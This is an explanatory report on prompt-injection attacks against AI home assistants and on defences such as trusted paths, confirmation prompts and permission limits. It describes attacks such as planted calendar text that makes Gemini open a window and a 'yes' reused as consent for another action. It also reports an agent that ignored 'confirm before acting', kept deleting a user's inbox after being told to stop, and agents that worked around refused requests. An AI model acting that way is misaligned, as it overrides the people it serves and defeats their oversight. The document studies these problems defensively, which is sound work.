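Even a switch that physically disconnects the microphone blocks only spoken commands, such as one shouted through the letterbox. An attacker can still put an instruction in a calendar or send a command from a stolen account.

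A sliding camera shutter is the easiest of these to check because the user can see that it covers the lens. It blocks the camera's view regardless of what the software does, although the microphone can still pick up conversation.

### Secrets that the system shows the user

Banks have tried to prove that their websites are genuine by showing each customer a picture the customer chose earlier. A fake site shouldn't be able to show the picture, so the bank tells customers not to enter their password if it is missing. An assistant could do something similar by saying a secret phrase before an important answer.

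In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested the pictures on 67 customers of one bank, who did small tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of their last statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of those 39 also read that the doctor was concerned about security.

The researchers first removed the signs of an encrypted connection, and all 63 people whose behaviour they could confirm entered their passwords. They then replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature. The notice misspelled "maintenance", but 58 of 60 people entered their passwords, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts. A full-page browser warning worked better, but 8 of 22 people on their own accounts still logged in.

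The participants may have been unusually compliant. Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argues that people in a Harvard classroom would want to finish their tasks and please the researchers. He also suspects the study lost the most cautious people, because three refused to sign the consent form over privacy concerns and five said they had forgotten their login details. This second objection is reasonable, but it can't explain most of the result. If all eight had used their own accounts and refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 33 people (70%) would still have entered their passwords.

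Lee and Bauer later ran an experiment outside the classroom. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, 482 people used a simulated bank website on their own computers over several days. When the security image disappeared, 73% still entered their passwords. Paying people more or reminding them about security made no difference. Fewer people logged in without the image if it had previously blinked, but requiring them to click on it didn't help.

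Lee and Bauer also discuss a study by Herzberg and Margulies in which about 60% of users detected the fake site. The participants were taking computer science courses, knew that attacks might happen and could earn bonus points for spotting them. The researchers also excluded the 26% who didn't try. Most ordinary users probably wouldn't react to a missing picture, and a missing phrase in a spoken answer seems even easier to overlook.

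An attacker may also be able to present the right secret. Schechter and colleagues note that a fake site can fetch a customer's picture from the real bank and display it. A spoken phrase is easier to steal, because anyone in the room can hear it. A hijacked assistant is still the real assistant, so it already has the phrase and can say it just before a false answer. The phrase could help show that the service is real, but not that the household gave the instruction or that the report is true.

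A familiar secret can make people less careful. One participant in the bank study said he had ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the correct picture.

### A trusted path for a speaker without a screen

A trusted path lets the user communicate with the part of a system they have to trust, over a link that other software can't imitate or intercept. The best-known example is Ctrl+Alt+Delete on a Windows computer. Windows doesn't pass that key combination to ordinary programs, so a program that draws a fake login screen can't respond to it with another fake screen. The user has to remember to press the keys, but doesn't have to notice that something is missing.

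In 2018, the word "exit" was a limited trusted path on Alexa. Alexa acted on it directly, so a skill couldn't ignore it or pretend to quit. But this helped only against skills, and if the assistant itself is compromised, the user needs a path that bypasses it.

A speaker without a screen could have a physical button connected to a small controller separate from the language model. Pressing the button would cut the model off from the loudspeaker and turn on a light that only the controller could operate. Ordinary software would then read out the latest device commands in a fixed form, such as "bedroom window, open, 2:14 p.m., sent by the assistant". The user should believe the list only after pressing the button and seeing the light, because a compromised assistant could recite a false list in the same voice.

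Neither Amazon nor Google seems to offer anything like this. It would work well against a hijack, because planted text can mislead the model but can't press a button or change the controller's wiring. It would be less useful against someone inside the vendor's cloud if the list of commands came from there. Attestation could help show that the controller was running the right software, but not that the list it received was complete.

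### Why the phone app is only partly independent

A channel for checking or approving an action is independent if whoever controls the assistant does not also control the channel. Whether a phone app qualifies depends on where its information comes from and who else can log in, so running on a different device is not enough.

In a hijack, the app is usually a good check. The screen that shows the window's position can get it from the home-control software without involving the language model. Typing a question to the assistant inside the app is no better than asking the speaker, because the same model may answer. Third parties may also be able to put text in the app. Zhang and colleagues found that a skill, Alexa's term for an add-on, could send a card with a false phone number or web address to the companion app. Amazon still lets financial skills use a card as the written confirmation of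 a transaction, although an email or text message would be more independent.

An intruder who takes over the account can open the same app the household uses and may be able to change its alerts. A Google account may also include the household's email. The intruder could then delete a warning from the lock maker, or use a password-reset message to get into the household's account with the lock maker.

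The table shows how far each method would help someone find out whether the bedroom window is open.

| What the third party has | Asking the assistant | App on the same account | Window maker's own app | Looking at the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that the assistant follows | May be false | Usually accurate | Usually accurate | Accurate |
| The assistant account | Usually accurate | Usually accurate, but the intruder may turn off alerts | Accurate unless the intruder can get into that account too | Accurate |
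| Access to the assistant vendor's cloud | May be false | May be false | Usually accurate | Accurate |
| Control of the window's software | May be false | May be false | May be false | Accurate |

The window maker's app fails in the last row because all three electronic methods depend on what the window reports about itself. Someone away from home could ask a neighbour to look, or use a camera from another company on a separate account with a different recovery email.

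## Why people seldom notice a compromised assistant

People seldom have a reason to suspect that an assistant is compromised, because nearly everything a compromised assistant does in a house also happens in houses that nobody has attacked. They could see whether a window is open by looking at it, but they look only when they already suspect something.

### Effects that look like ordinary faults

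Suppose a family finds the kitchen window open. Somebody may have left it that way, the assistant may have misheard a request about the blinds, the motor may have a fault, or an attacker may have opened it. The window looks the same in every case, so the family will sensibly consider familiar explanations first. Someone who already finds Gemini for Home unreliable will probably assume it made another mistake and investigate no further.

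*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If the air conditioner is cooling a room while the heater is on, a resident may have made a mistake, or an attacker may be trying to waste electricity. The researchers built 4,400 test cases and tested whether 13 language models could tell the normal ones from the odd ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 66.1% accuracy when given the state of every device at one moment, and 57.8% when given a sequence of events. Newer models probably do better. The researchers made the odd cases by editing normal ones, so the scores may not carry over to real homes.

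Even when a model detected a problem, it often got the cause wrong. A better model can only partly fix this, because a mistake and an attack can leave the devices in the same state. Telling them apart then requires information beyond the state of the devices, such as who gave the command.

### Empty houses and delayed effects

Nobody will notice a window that opens and closes again while everyone is out. An intruder with access to the account can choose such a moment. An attacker who plants a calendar invitation has less control over timing, because the user has to talk to the assistant first, but the user can do that away from home. Someone on a train who asks the Gemini phone app about the week's meetings could set off the attack at home without seeing or hearing the window move.

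People tend to look for causes in whatever happened just before, so a delay hides the cause even from someone who sees the effect. In the attack by Nassi and colleagues, the user said "thanks" just before the effect. A false preference in the assistant's memory could take effect weeks after the attack, when nobody remembers the conversation that put it there.

### Other residents and forgotten automations

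In a shared home, anyone who finds the heating on can assume that somebody else wanted it on. The only way to rule this out is to ask everyone, and some will have forgotten or won't admit it. Someone who lives alone knows that no other resident was responsible.

A homeowner may have forgotten some of her own automations. A rule she wrote two winters ago might open the bathroom window whenever the humidity rises. Rules that depend on a model's description of a camera image are harder to predict, because the same delivery van may trigger one on Monday but not on Tuesday. When the blinds come down for no obvious reason, she has to rule out every automation that could have lowered them before an attack becomes the most likely explanation.

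### How much an odd event should worry someone

One odd event is weak evidence that an assistant has been compromised. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 home in 1,000 has a compromised assistant in a given week, and that something odd happens that week in 50% of those homes and 5% of other homes. Only about 1% of the homes where something odd happens would then have a compromised assistant. Suppose also that when households check the record of commands, it shows that no resident asked for the action in 90% of compromised cases and 2% of the others. That finding would raise the probability to about 31%.

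| Out of 100,000 homes | Compromised | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| All homes | 100 | 99,900 |
| Something odd happens | 50 | 4,995 |
| The record also shows that no resident asked | 45 | About 100 |

Of the 5,045 homes where something odd happens, 50 are compromised, which is about 1%. A family that shrugs at an open window is therefore right about 99 times in 100. With the record as well, the chance rises to 45 in 145, or about 31%. In the form of Bayes' rule that uses odds, the same calculation is

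(1/999) × (0.50/0.05) × (0.90/0.02) ≈ 0.45

and odds of 0.45 to 1 are a probability of 31%.

A week without odd behavior is also weak evidence that an assistant has not been compromised. Half of compromised homes see nothing odd in that time, so such a week only lowers the chance of compromise from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

The last step assumes that the two observations are independent within each group, so that among sound homes, an odd event doesn't make it more likely that the record shows no request from a resident. In practice it probably does, because automations are a common cause of odd events, and if an automation opened the window, nobody asked for it. If the record showed no request in 20% of the sound homes where something odd happened, instead of 2%, there would be 999 sound homes in the last row, and the chance of a compromise would be only about 4%. A household would have to rule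 out its automations as well before the record became strong evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the record is accurate. An intruder who uses a resident's login may appear in it as that resident, so 90% is too optimistic for a stolen account.

The starting figure matters at least as much. There is no known case of prompt injection against an unsuspecting household, so 1 in 1,000 is probably far too high for that kind of attack. If the true figure were 1 in 100,000, the chance would still be below half a percent after both observations. But a woman whose former partner set up the devices, left angrily and may still have a login might reasonably start at 1 in 10. For her, one odd event, such as the open window, raises the chance to 53%, and the record then raises it to 98%.

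### What owners did when told of an infection

The closest evidence from real homes is from studies of Mirai, a family of malware that infects devices such as cameras, routers and video recorders, often by trying factory passwords. Infected devices search the internet for others to infect and can join online attacks on strangers. Internet providers can recognise this traffic, so they may know about an infection before the owner does.

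*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 123 customers of a European internet provider who had infected devices. The provider quarantined 40 of them by blocking nearly all their internet access and showing them a page about the infection. It sent another 40 only an email and did not tell the remaining 43 for 14 days.

| What the provider did | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
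|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 92% | 26 hours |

The email made no measurable difference. The researchers later interviewed 16 customers who had been sent it, and only eight remembered receiving it. Some customers suspected that their notification was phishing, and one thought the researchers' call was a scam. Any warning about a hijacked assistant would face the same problem.

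The 74% in the first row probably isn't good news about owners. Mirai usually disappears when a device restarts, so many people must have removed it by unplugging something, without knowing it was there. Restarting doesn't explain why the devices stayed clean, since most of the vulnerable devices that the researchers restarted in their laboratory caught Mirai again within an hour. Çetin and colleagues admit they have no satisfactory explanation. Unlike Mirai, a false preference in an assistant's memory would remain after the owner unplugged the speaker.

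About a third of the quarantined customers, including those in an earlier part of the study, said they had run antivirus software on a PC, which can't clean an infected camera. These customers took longer to get rid of the infection, but about 90% had done so within two weeks, often because they had also disconnected a device. Customers' confidence in their ability to solve such problems was unrelated to whether they succeeded.

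*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of how often owners act without a warning. Researchers studied 177 of a Dutch provider's customers who had infected devices, and surveyed 95 of them by phone. Of the 45 respondents who had heard nothing from the provider, 33 had taken none of its five recommended steps in two weeks. The other 12 had mostly just identified a device, some because it was malfunctioning or needed an update.

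Some of these infections may have been on devices used to control the home. Of the 95 customers, 33 thought the infected device was a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that hobbyists often use for home automation. At the time, a variant of Mirai was exploiting a flaw in Domoticz, an open-source home automation program.

Of 50 surveyed customers who received a warning, 46 took at least one recommended step, although only 12 took all five, and 43 got rid of the infection. Of 45 who received no warning, 23 got rid of it. Because a fault in the provider's mail server moved 43 people from the email group to the group that received no warning, the study provides little evidence about email, but its comparison of quarantine with no warning is still useful.

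In *The Thing Doesn't Have a Name*, Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) listened by phone as 17 owners followed similar advice and described what they were doing. One owner counted 22 connected devices. Nobody named more than one device as possibly infected, and eight people chose one that had recently given them trouble. One man who had noticed nothing wrong asked, "So what is the problem?" Choosing a troublesome device risks mistaking a fault for an attack, the reverse of the earlier confusion. A camera that keeps freezing may just be faulty, and an infected device may work perfectly.

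Only four of the 17 completed all the steps. Fourteen were clean in the four days after the call, though three of these had another infection within two weeks. None of the owners got feedback on whether the malware had gone.

A Mirai infection is harder to notice than an open window because it mostly harms other people. These studies are therefore more relevant to an assistant that secretly copies emails than to one that moves things around the house. They also show how little owners can see of what their devices are doing. Similarly, many speaker owners assumed a voice app had closed when it said goodbye or went silent.

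### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

Recent experiments have tested how well people supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. None took place in a home, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether residents notice a hijacked home assistant.

The largest study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), recruited 303 people online. Each person used an agent for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails, and every task contained an attack. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. The instructions encouraged people to concentrate on the task, because people who expect an attack look harder for one. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people supervised an agent on manipulative websites, also hid its purpose from them.

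Li and colleagues asked people afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual. When people had seen only a general notice at the start, they answered "yes" or "unsure" 8.6% of the time and described the attack correctly only 2.7% of the time. A reminder beside each of the agent's answers raised the rate of "yes" or "unsure" answers to 20%, and an alert that interrupted people's work raised it to 25%.

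The paper presents these percentages as shares of participants, but its counts fit shares of tasks better, since 85 of the 303 people (28%) apparently noticed at least one attack. It also gives two different sets of sizes for the three groups. Counting "unsure" as noticing makes people look more observant than they were. More importantly, every task contained an attack, so somebody who distrusted everything would have got a perfect score, and the experiment can't show how often people would suspect an honest agent. The calculation above needs that rate too, so the 25% figure isn't enough on its own.

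The interrupting alert worked best when people could easily check the agent's answer. It raised the detection rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. A resident at home can see within seconds that a window is open, but she can't tell by looking who opened it.

People also learn to stop checking through ordinary use. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." They then had 36 people write programs with an AI agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily found an error when it made a test fail, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the error and still felt confident that they had looked properly.

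The study by Dissanayake and colleagues is about faulty code, not attacks, but the same habit would help a hijacked assistant go unnoticed. If an assistant handles nearly all of a household's commands well, the household can reasonably trust it with the next one. But a record of working well is poor evidence that nobody has hijacked the assistant, because a hijacked one can also turn on the kitchen light when asked.

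Warnings can even add to this trust. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who missed the attacks often trusted agents more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

### Teaching people to notice, or not relying on them

Li and colleagues argue that people can learn to notice attacks by experiencing simulated ones. Among participants who saw reminders or alerts and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. But that figure leaves out everyone who missed the attack, and the researchers didn't test whether these participants would catch the next one. In the same study, people who said beforehand that they often double-checked AI noticed attacks about as rarely as those who said they checked less often (8.3% versus 8.2% of the time).

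Greater caution may not help much even if it lasts. Suppose training leads residents to notice something odd in 80% of compromised homes instead of 50%, but also in 8% of uncompromised homes instead of 5%. If 100 of 100,000 homes were compromised, 30 more compromised households and about 3,000 more uncompromised ones would notice something. The chance that a household that noticed something had found a real attack would still be about 1%. Training improves the odds only if it helps people distinguish attacks from faults, and nobody has shown that it does so in a home.

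The evidence better supports the opposing view, that a home should stay safe even if nobody notices anything. Even when an alert interrupted them, people missed three-quarters of the attacks, and that alert appeared because the system had already flagged the agent's output as suspicious. In the Mirai trial, the provider got results by cutting off the connection, while an email that relied on the owner's attention had no measurable effect. People who are out or asleep can't act as a safeguard, and neither can young children.

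The quarantine worked partly because Mirai's traffic has a distinctive pattern that very rarely produces a false alarm. A command from a hijacked assistant has no such pattern, and a vendor that shut down the heating every time something looked odd would soon lose its customers. The household also knows things that the vendor can learn only by asking, such as whether anyone wanted the window open or whether a former partner should still have a login.

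For windows and locks, then, it makes sense to limit in advance what the assistant can do, and to treat residents' suspicion as extra protection. Teaching residents is still worthwhile when it covers particular facts, such as that antivirus software on a laptop won't clean a camera. People also seem much better at responding to a specific warning than at noticing trouble unprompted. Asking residents about a particular action before the window moves would use what they know without requiring constant suspicion, provided they haven't got into the habit of approving everything.

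## Asking the user before acting

A confirmation requires the user to approve a particular action before the assistant carries it out. Google lists a "user confirmation framework" as one of the five layers of defense it has built into Gemini against prompt injection.

### What a "yes" has to establish

An approval is useful only if the user knows what the assistant is about to do, the software then does exactly that, and the person who answered has the authority to decide. A spoken "yes" doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

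If a hijacked assistant asks, "Shall I finish that off for you?", the user may agree without learning that a window is involved. When the model words the question, planted text that influences the model can also influence the wording. It is safer for ordinary software to fill in a fixed sentence from the tool call, such as "Open the bedroom window?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen designed along these lines, which takes its facts from a separate record of events and never from the agent's account. Even a clear question fails if the user is only half listening.

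The software may also carry out something the user didn't approve. A language model has to infer from context what a "yes" refers to. Or Yair's team at SafeBreach, whose work on notifications came out in June 2026, found that Gemini could treat a "yes" to one question as consent to another. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) describes the result as actions "the user never knowingly approved". Google mitigated the problem in mid-November 2025 by improving its content classifiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. Better classifiers make planted text less likely to reach the model, but they don't limit a "yes" to the action the user was asked about, though Google may have changed that as well.

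Nassi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an expert would need several months to get past the combined defences they had rated. SafeBreach reported its finding to Google just under six months after that team's first report, which is compatible with the estimate but a poor test of it. Yair had also worked on the first study, so he already knew Gemini unusually well, and the defences Google deployed may not match the set the researchers rated.

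A program can tie the user's answer to a specific action without relying on the model. It stores the pending tool call, shows it to the user, and accepts one answer within a set time, for example 30 seconds. If the call then changes from "bedroom window" to "all windows", the approval lapses and the program must ask again. Hossain and colleagues include a check of this kind, and they cite work on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the software executes.

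The third and simplest failure is that anyone within earshot can say "yes", including a young child or a voice on the television. Google says its Continued Conversation feature, which lets people reply without the wake word, works for everyone in the home, including guests, once someone has enabled it. Requiring a voice match or a PIN limits who can answer, though someone could clone a voice or overhear a PIN.

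When an action needs the user's approval, the program that runs the tool call has to refuse until it has that approval. Telling the assistant to ask first is not enough, because the model may not follow the instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A saved preference such as "check with me before opening windows" has the same weakness.

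### Approval by habit

The best data on habitual approval come from coding agents, because their users answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of habitual approval, since most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would have approved nearly all of them too.

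Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A household that had to approve 40 actions a day would reach its fiftieth prompt on the second day, although attention may well recover somewhat overnight.

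The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone asked about her own front door. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a product change that replaced most prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 (89.6%).

Asking a resident would probably help more than the test showed. The commands in the test were dangerous no matter who asked for them, and a program can learn to recognise such commands. But whether opening a window is harmful depends on whether somebody wanted it open, which a resident would know.

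Users who are tired of prompts also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding tool start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and attributed 105 of them partly to problems with human review. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide. At home, a family might similarly turn off every confirmation after a week of being asked about the hall light.

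Software can't safely treat these approvals as evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. This matters for proposals to have a program decide on the user's behalf, such as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which asked people to respond to invented situations as if they were training a future personal assistant. People may answer these more thoughtfully than a prompt that appears while they're cooking. A system trained on the kitchen prompts instead could infer that the household was happy for anything to open at any time.

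### Fewer prompts, plainer wording and delays

The evidence is mixed on whether asking users less often keeps them from approving actions by habit. Yan had 113 people, none of them from the software industry, supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that she was travelling. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven excessive ones. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

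| | Asked every time | Model chose when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approved the public post about travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Excessive actions blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The groups with fewer prompts made no better decisions, and people who had written their own rules made worse ones. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved most of the requests. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The rule writers felt no less in control than the other groups.

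The result is limited because many of the excessive actions looked helpful, like a $12 travel insurance policy, and none was an attack. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group after random assignment had ended. And a drop from 18 prompts to 11 in an 11-minute session may be too small to show what happens over months. Still, the "never" rules worked every time they applied, blocking 31 excessive actions without needing anyone's attention. A household that doesn't need to open the front door by voice would do better to forbid it than to have the assistant ask.

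People seem to approve fewer harmful requests when the prompt is clearer. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. When the prompt gave a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the requests they should have refused. When it gave the exact details, such as the file and the recipient, they approved 43%. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps lowered the figure to 33%. The last version contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined consequence in a plain sentence, and people approved 24%.

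Unsafe approvals were an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the plain sentence than with the log, but this could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The overall fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 24% is much more convincing, though approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Prompts would probably work less well in real homes, because half the requests in the study were bad and people at home would almost never see a bad one.

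Stating the consequence of an action matters most when each step looks harmless. If an assistant asks to switch off the hall camera and, ten minutes later, asks to open the hall window, the user might say yes to both. The user might refuse if the second request were "Open the hall window while the hall camera is off?" The software can only ask this if it has kept track of the camera. Hossain and colleagues built a program to find such connections, and it detected 89% of the 120 violations it was tested on.

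Some designers slow people down instead, for example by disabling the approve button for two seconds. This should prevent accidental taps when a prompt appears under a moving thumb, but somebody who approves out of habit will just wait. More time doesn't guarantee a better decision. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took longer with the log than with the plain sentence (a median of 39 seconds versus 33), yet they approved more unsafe requests with the log.

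### Which actions should need approval

An assistant should ask the user before acting if a mistake could do serious harm or would be hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from a mistake, and asking for extra confirmation when recovery is difficult. Anthropic considered both severity and reversibility when it graded the damage in real coding sessions from 0 to 10. A fully reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10.

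Household actions are better ranked by the worst thing that could plausibly happen before someone undoes them than by whether they can be reversed. Anyone can close an open window, but that won't bring back a stolen laptop. A boiler is easy to switch off, but if the family is on holiday, nobody may notice for days that it is on. The same action therefore deserves a higher rank when the house is empty. Direction matters too, since locking a door is usually safer than unlocking it, though not when a child has gone out without a key.

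The assistant should also become more cautious once it has read something from outside the household, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a message notification. This rule would have caught the calendar attack. After Gemini had read out the week's events and the user had said "thanks", the command to open the window would have moved up a rank. The higher rank has to last for as long as the outside text stays in the context. The rule should also cover anything the assistant saved to memory from such text, or an attacker could wait for the next conversation.

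| Rank | Examples | Normally | After reading outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamps, music, closing a window | Acts at once | Acts and offers an undo button |
| 2 | Blinds, heating within its usual range | Acts and offers an undo button | Asks first |
| 3 | Opening a window, switching off a camera | Asks first | Asks on an unlocked phone |
| 4 | Unlocking a door, disarming the alarm, adding a member to the home | Asks on an unlocked phone | Asks on an unlocked phone |

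In a hypothetical day of 40 actions, 26 have rank 1, ten have rank 2, three have rank 3 and one has rank 4. If the assistant always asks, the household answers 40 questions. Under the ranking, the household answers four if the assistant reads nothing from outside. If eight of the actions follow an email or a calendar entry (five of rank 1, two of rank 2 and one of rank 3), the two rank 2 actions also need approval. The household then answers six questions, two of which go to a phone.

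Asking the user about six decisions a day instead of all 40 would mean 180 questions over 30 days instead of 1,200. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 seconds with the short prompt, so always asking would take about 11 minutes a day. People needed 33 seconds per decision with the fuller prompt, so six decisions would take a little over three minutes a day. Both totals are probably too high, because questions about windows should be quicker to answer than questions about invoices.

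The result depends on how often the assistant reads outside text, and the people who benefit most from these products have it read their calendars all day. If all 40 actions followed outside content, the household would answer 14 questions, which is still far fewer than 40 but perhaps enough for the habit to form.

Some questions can also cover more than one action. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a system that reuses an approval within set limits. In a home, the user might allow any temperature between 17 and 21 degrees until Sunday. The study tested the system on only 16 people, and it concerns AI assistants in general rather than homes. The idea suits heating well because the temperature limits also restrict the damage a compromised assistant could do, but permission to open any window until Sunday would make a burglary easier.

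Ranking requires information about what each device does, but a smart plug looks the same to the assistant whether it powers a lamp or an electric heater. Yan tested a language model that used developers' descriptions of tools to sort them by their consequences. When a simulated user forbade a kind of action, the model let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. The owner would therefore have to check the ranks, at least for plugs and for anything with a vague name like "Switch 3".

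### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Excluding a device from the assistant's permissions works even when nobody is paying attention. In Home Assistant, for example, an owner can expose the lamps and the heating to the language model but not the front door lock. A planted instruction may still cause the model to try to unlock the door, but the model has no tool for doing so.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez chose the broader programming interface and had to build their own limits. They gave the agent a temporary access token, which an authorised user could revoke from the settings page at any time. They wrote its tools by hand, kept it away from the operating system and network settings, and connected no critical devices. When they asked the agent for restricted information, it couldn't get it, but it tried to find it with the tools it had.

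People in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that an agent carried on with another approach after they refused a request. One person had refused several and couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. A home assistant that isn't allowed to open the bedroom window could run a scene called "fresh air" that opens it. The owner has to keep the assistant from using any scene, script or automation that moves an excluded device, and a refusal to open the window should cover every way of opening it.

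Google offers less choice in the Gemini phone app. The app's help page describes connecting or disconnecting Google Home only as a whole. To keep Gemini from controlling the shutters, a household might have to remove them from the account or disconnect Google Home entirely.

Barring the assistant from opening windows and doors hurts people who can't reach a window handle or walk to the door, and who may have bought it for exactly those actions. For them, a good confirmation prompt is more useful than tight limits on what the assistant can do.

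### Other ways of asking

European payment law offers a model for approving one exact action. Since September 2019, a bank that asks a customer to authenticate an online payment has had to show the amount and the payee. The customer's approval generates a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The requirements also vary with risk, as banks can skip this step for many payments under €30 and for payees the customer has listed as trusted.

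Before acting, a home assistant could send "Open the bedroom window, requested at 2:14 p.m. after reading your calendar" to the user's phone, and the user would unlock the screen to approve it. This check doesn't help against someone who has taken over the account and can approve the request in the same app.

Malware on the phone could still show one action and approve another. Android Protected Confirmation, which Google introduced in 2018, addresses this on phones that support it. A protected part of the phone displays a short message that ordinary apps can't alter or cover. The user approves with a physical button, and the phone signs the exact text with a key that the apps can't read. The service receiving the signature can check that the text matches the action. Neither Google nor Amazon seems to use this for home devices, and an attacker is unlikely to use phone malware to open a window.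 Protected Confirmation would make more sense for adding a new member to the home, because an intruder added this way would have lasting access.

With a countdown, the assistant acts unless someone cancels. For example, it announces that it will open the window in ten seconds, and anyone can press a button to stop it. When someone is in the room, this catches many misheard commands with almost no effort. But if everybody is out or asleep, the window opens. Countdowns therefore suit blinds and heating in an occupied room but are a bad choice for locks.

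Requiring two residents to approve unlocking a door would protect against one stolen phone or one careless tap. Suppose each resident wrongly approves 24% of bad requests, as people did with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study. If they decide independently, both would approve about 6% of bad requests. But each also approves only 86% of legitimate requests, so about 26% of those would fail. The 6% is also optimistic, since the second person may approve a request because the first one did.

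Requiring two people to approve an action doesn't work for people who live alone, and it could be dangerous for someone who lives with an abuser, who could refuse to approve unlocking the door. The requirement must never apply to leaving the house. It makes more sense for rare changes, such as giving a new person access to the lock, though even then an abuser could block a change that the other person needs.

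| Way of asking | Does the user know the action? | Can the approval be used for something else? | Who can approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Only if the question names it | Yes, if the model interprets the answer | Anyone within earshot |
| Prompt on an unlocked phone | Yes, if they read it | Not if the software ties it to one action | Anyone who can unlock the phone |
| Protected display | Yes, if they read it, even with malware on the phone | No, if the service checks the signed text | Anyone holding the phone, unless the app also checks identity |
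| Countdown | Only if they are there and paying attention | Not if the software ties it to one action | Nobody has to |
| Two residents | Two people have a chance to notice | Not if the software ties it to one action | Two people together |

### What Google, Amazon and Apple require

All three companies treat unlocking a door as a special case. The Gemini phone app passes such requests to Google Home, and Google says that Gemini can't complete any action on a security device that requires a PIN. In August 2025, a Google community specialist said in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN* that this restriction covered garage doors and that the older Google Assistant still allowed such commands. The transfer to Google Home confirms the request fairly well, because the user has to operate the lock on an ordinary screen.

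Google's digital house key doesn't involve the assistant. Alexander describes a hands-free option as well as a tap, so a compatible door can unlock without anyone approving that particular unlocking. This doesn't help an attacker who has hijacked the assistant, but it might help a thief who has the phone.

Amazon lets Alexa unlock doors with a spoken PIN. When Amazon introduced the feature, Consumer Reports wrote that it was off by default and that turning it on required the account password. In a help page from January, the lock maker Solity (2026) still instructs owners to enable voice unlocking and create a four-digit PIN. The security company Alarm.com also requires a PIN for opening a garage door and disarming the alarm, according to *Alarm.com Skill*, and lets customers block these commands. Its customers can say the PIN within the command, as in "tell Alarm.com to unlock the door with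 1-2-3-4". This is quick, but the user gives the code before hearing what Alexa understood. A household that changes how its garage door connects to Alexa should test the PIN again, because the new connection may not require it.

Apple relies on the phone instead. *Control your home with Siri* says that the user has to unlock the device before Siri will unlock a door. A garage door owner replying to fred242 (2024) on Apple's support forum reports the same requirement, even when asking Siri from the car. A HomePod speaker has no screen to unlock, and eufy's *Apple Home Feature Guide* says that its locks can't be unlocked by voice through one.

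| Action | Gemini phone app | Alexa | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | Sends the user to Google Home | Spoken PIN, once the owner enables it | Unlocked phone |
| Open a garage door | Blocked | Spoken PIN with Alarm.com | Unlocked phone, according to one owner |
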